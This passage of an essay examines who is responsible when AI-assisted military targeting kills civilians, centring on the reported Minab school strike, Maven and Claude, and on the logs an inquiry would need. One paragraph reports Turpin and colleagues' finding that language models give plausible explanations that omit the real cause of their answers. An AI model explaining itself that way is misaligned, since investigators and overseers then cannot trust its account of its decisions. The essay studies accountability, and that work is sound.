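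The operator may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who they said had been streaming a television programme. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also blamed her inattention, but they criticised Uber for failures she could not have fixed, including supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

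To judge the lieutenant fairly, a court would need to ask what she could have discovered in forty seconds and whether a refusal would have stopped the strike. If the software hid the photographs of customers queuing for bread, convicting her won't help her successor see them. A conviction may make her successor reject more targets, which could save some civilians, but the successor would still have the same software and only forty seconds.

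### How leaders and suppliers can use both

Before a strike, a minister can tell the public that a person approves every target, so the software needs no special rules. Afterwards, he can blame that person or say that the software made a mistake nobody could have foreseen. In the dispute over Lavender, blaming a permissive threshold rather than hurried reviewers shifts responsibility to the higher-ranking people who set the threshold.

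A supplier can add a confirmation button and write into the contract that the customer must verify every target. The button may be a useful safeguard, but it also lets the supplier blame someone else. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Erfan. This is partly fair, because Palantir didn't write the outdated database entry. But Erfan also relays that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If so, Palantir and some of the staff were each relying on the other to find the error. Palantir later added a function to look for such inconsistencies.

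It is harder to shift blame like this if the people who set the error threshold and the time limit have signed for them beforehand and the supplier has listed in writing the errors it knows about.

### What an inquiry needs

To decide between the lieutenant, the colonel and the supplier, investigators need records that somebody made at the time.

| Record | What it can show | What investigators can't tell without it |
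|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including those the software ranked low | Whether evidence of a bakery existed | Whether the lieutenant ignored it or never received it |
| Model version and settings | Which software ran, and who set the threshold | Whether an update or an intruder changed the result |
| The recommendation as it appeared on screen | What the lieutenant read, including any warning | Whether she dismissed a warning |
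| Time spent, and the number of targets waiting | How much review was possible | Whether she was careless or rushed |
| Reasons, written before the strike | What she believed | Whether her explanation is an excuse |

Suppose a lieutenant has forty seconds to check each target and uses only four. A log that records only her timing is evidence against her. If it also records that 300 targets were in the queue and that a colonel had ordered her to clear them by evening, it is evidence against the colonel. Whoever designs the log therefore has some influence over who is blamed.

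Running the software again is a poor substitute for records. The supplier may have retired the version that was used, and even the same model can produce a different answer the second time, as Jensen and colleagues found with their nuclear scenarios.

Asking the system to explain itself afterwards could be worse. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations were plausible but almost never mentioned the pattern. An investigator who asked a targeting model why it had chosen the bakery could get an equally plausible account unrelated to the cause. People also invent reasons after the event, so the lieutenant should write down her reasons before anyone knows the result.

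Secrecy lets a ministry mislead the public without destroying any records. It can release the pages showing that the operator took four seconds to decide, and classify the pages showing the queue of decisions waiting for her. This would be harder if a body outside the chain of command automatically received a copy of the logs. The proposed repository of failures and near misses would need the same records to be useful.

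### The Minab inquiry

The Pentagon has published no findings about the strike on the school in Minab, so most of what the public knows about its inquiry comes from unnamed officials. According to Airwars (2026), the official American position in June was that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By then, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians.

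The deaths are well documented. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people by name, most of them children aged 13 or younger. In April an Iranian prosecutor lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156, close to Airwars's count.

Investigators attributed the strike quickly. Two American officials said in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). President Trump had suggested that Iran did it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately.

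The rest has been slow. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members who took part. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that the findings reached Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers. That is believable for a database error this old, but according to Erfan, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to hold it back until after the November elections, and it had still not appeared by early December. By comparison, after an American aircraft killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military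 published a redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 people, though it charged nobody with a crime.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause, and several news organisations' sources agree on it. AI's role is unconfirmed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that Claude helps Maven identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to The Decoder, however, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes writes that Bloomberg had reported by autumn that Maven recommended the school site. These accounts could all be partly true, since a person's failure to correct a file can lead software to recommend a target. Without the recommendation log, nobody outside the inquiry can tell how much the software contributed to the error.

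Bloomberg's sources also said that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. If that is right, part of the responsibility lies with whoever made the cuts, but a prosecutor would struggle to connect a staffing order to one missile.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the school's block also contained lawful targets, namely buildings used by the Guards' navy. The legal dispute is therefore about the school building itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided weapons had hit the area, which makes a stray missile unlikely, and asked whether those responsible should have known that a school was there. Amnesty International (2026) found that the United States had broken the law of war by failing to take all feasible precautions, a breach that doesn't require intent.

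In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs. A prosecutor would probably have to show at least recklessness, and the most useful evidence would be the warnings that, according to CNN's sources cited in The New Arab, staff ignored. Investigators would need to know who saw those warnings and who decided to go ahead.

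### Scrutiny from outside

Courts are independent of the Pentagon but often can't hear the case. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued both the United States and companies that had worked on the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims because the law preserves the government's immunity for combat activities, and the court extended similar protection to the suppliers. The rule is meant to keep captains and engineers from worrying about lawsuits during a battle, but it also means that a foreign family harmed by military AI will probably never get an American judge to look at the logs.

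Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but doing so could expose its own officials to prosecution, since the same UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity. American military prosecutors have jurisdiction, but they work for the department that a trial would embarrass.

Congress has more leverage. In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) described an attempt to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he submitted the Minab investigation. The next month, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported a further demand for the findings. More than 120 Democratic members also wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties and AI targeting, but a minority party usually can't issue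 subpoenas. Even if cleared members read the report, secrecy rules limit what they can tell voters. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to put the secret Pentagon Papers on the record in 1971, but few members have done the same since.

Outside scrutiny often begins with a whistleblower. The army had covered up the My Lai massacre for a year when Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to the Pentagon and members of Congress. American law protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, though going to an inspector general looks less safe since the president dismissed so many of them. The law doesn't protect those who give classified documents to reporters. Daniel Hale, a former air force intelligence analyst,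 was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021 for leaking files on drone strikes. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence and covers even a leak that exposes only a mistake, though governments reasonably fear that one angry analyst could expose an informant.

AI makes whistleblowing harder because the knowledge is scattered among different people. The supplier's engineer knows how often the model mistakes bakeries for depots, but not which bakeries the air force hit. The officer who approved the strikes knows what she approved, but may never see an error rate. As a result, each might notice nothing worth reporting. Automation also reduces the number of potential witnesses.

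Reporters can work out some of what happened. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, General Milley called it "righteous". The *New York Times* used security-camera footage and interviews to show that the driver was an aid worker, and a week later the Pentagon admitted the mistake. Reporters could do this because they could gather the evidence on the street. At Minab, satellite images show the school's walls and relatives have named the dead, but neither source can show what was on a reviewer's screen. For that, reporters depend on officials, who may blame Maven to protect colleagues, or blame an old database to protect the programme that bought Maven.
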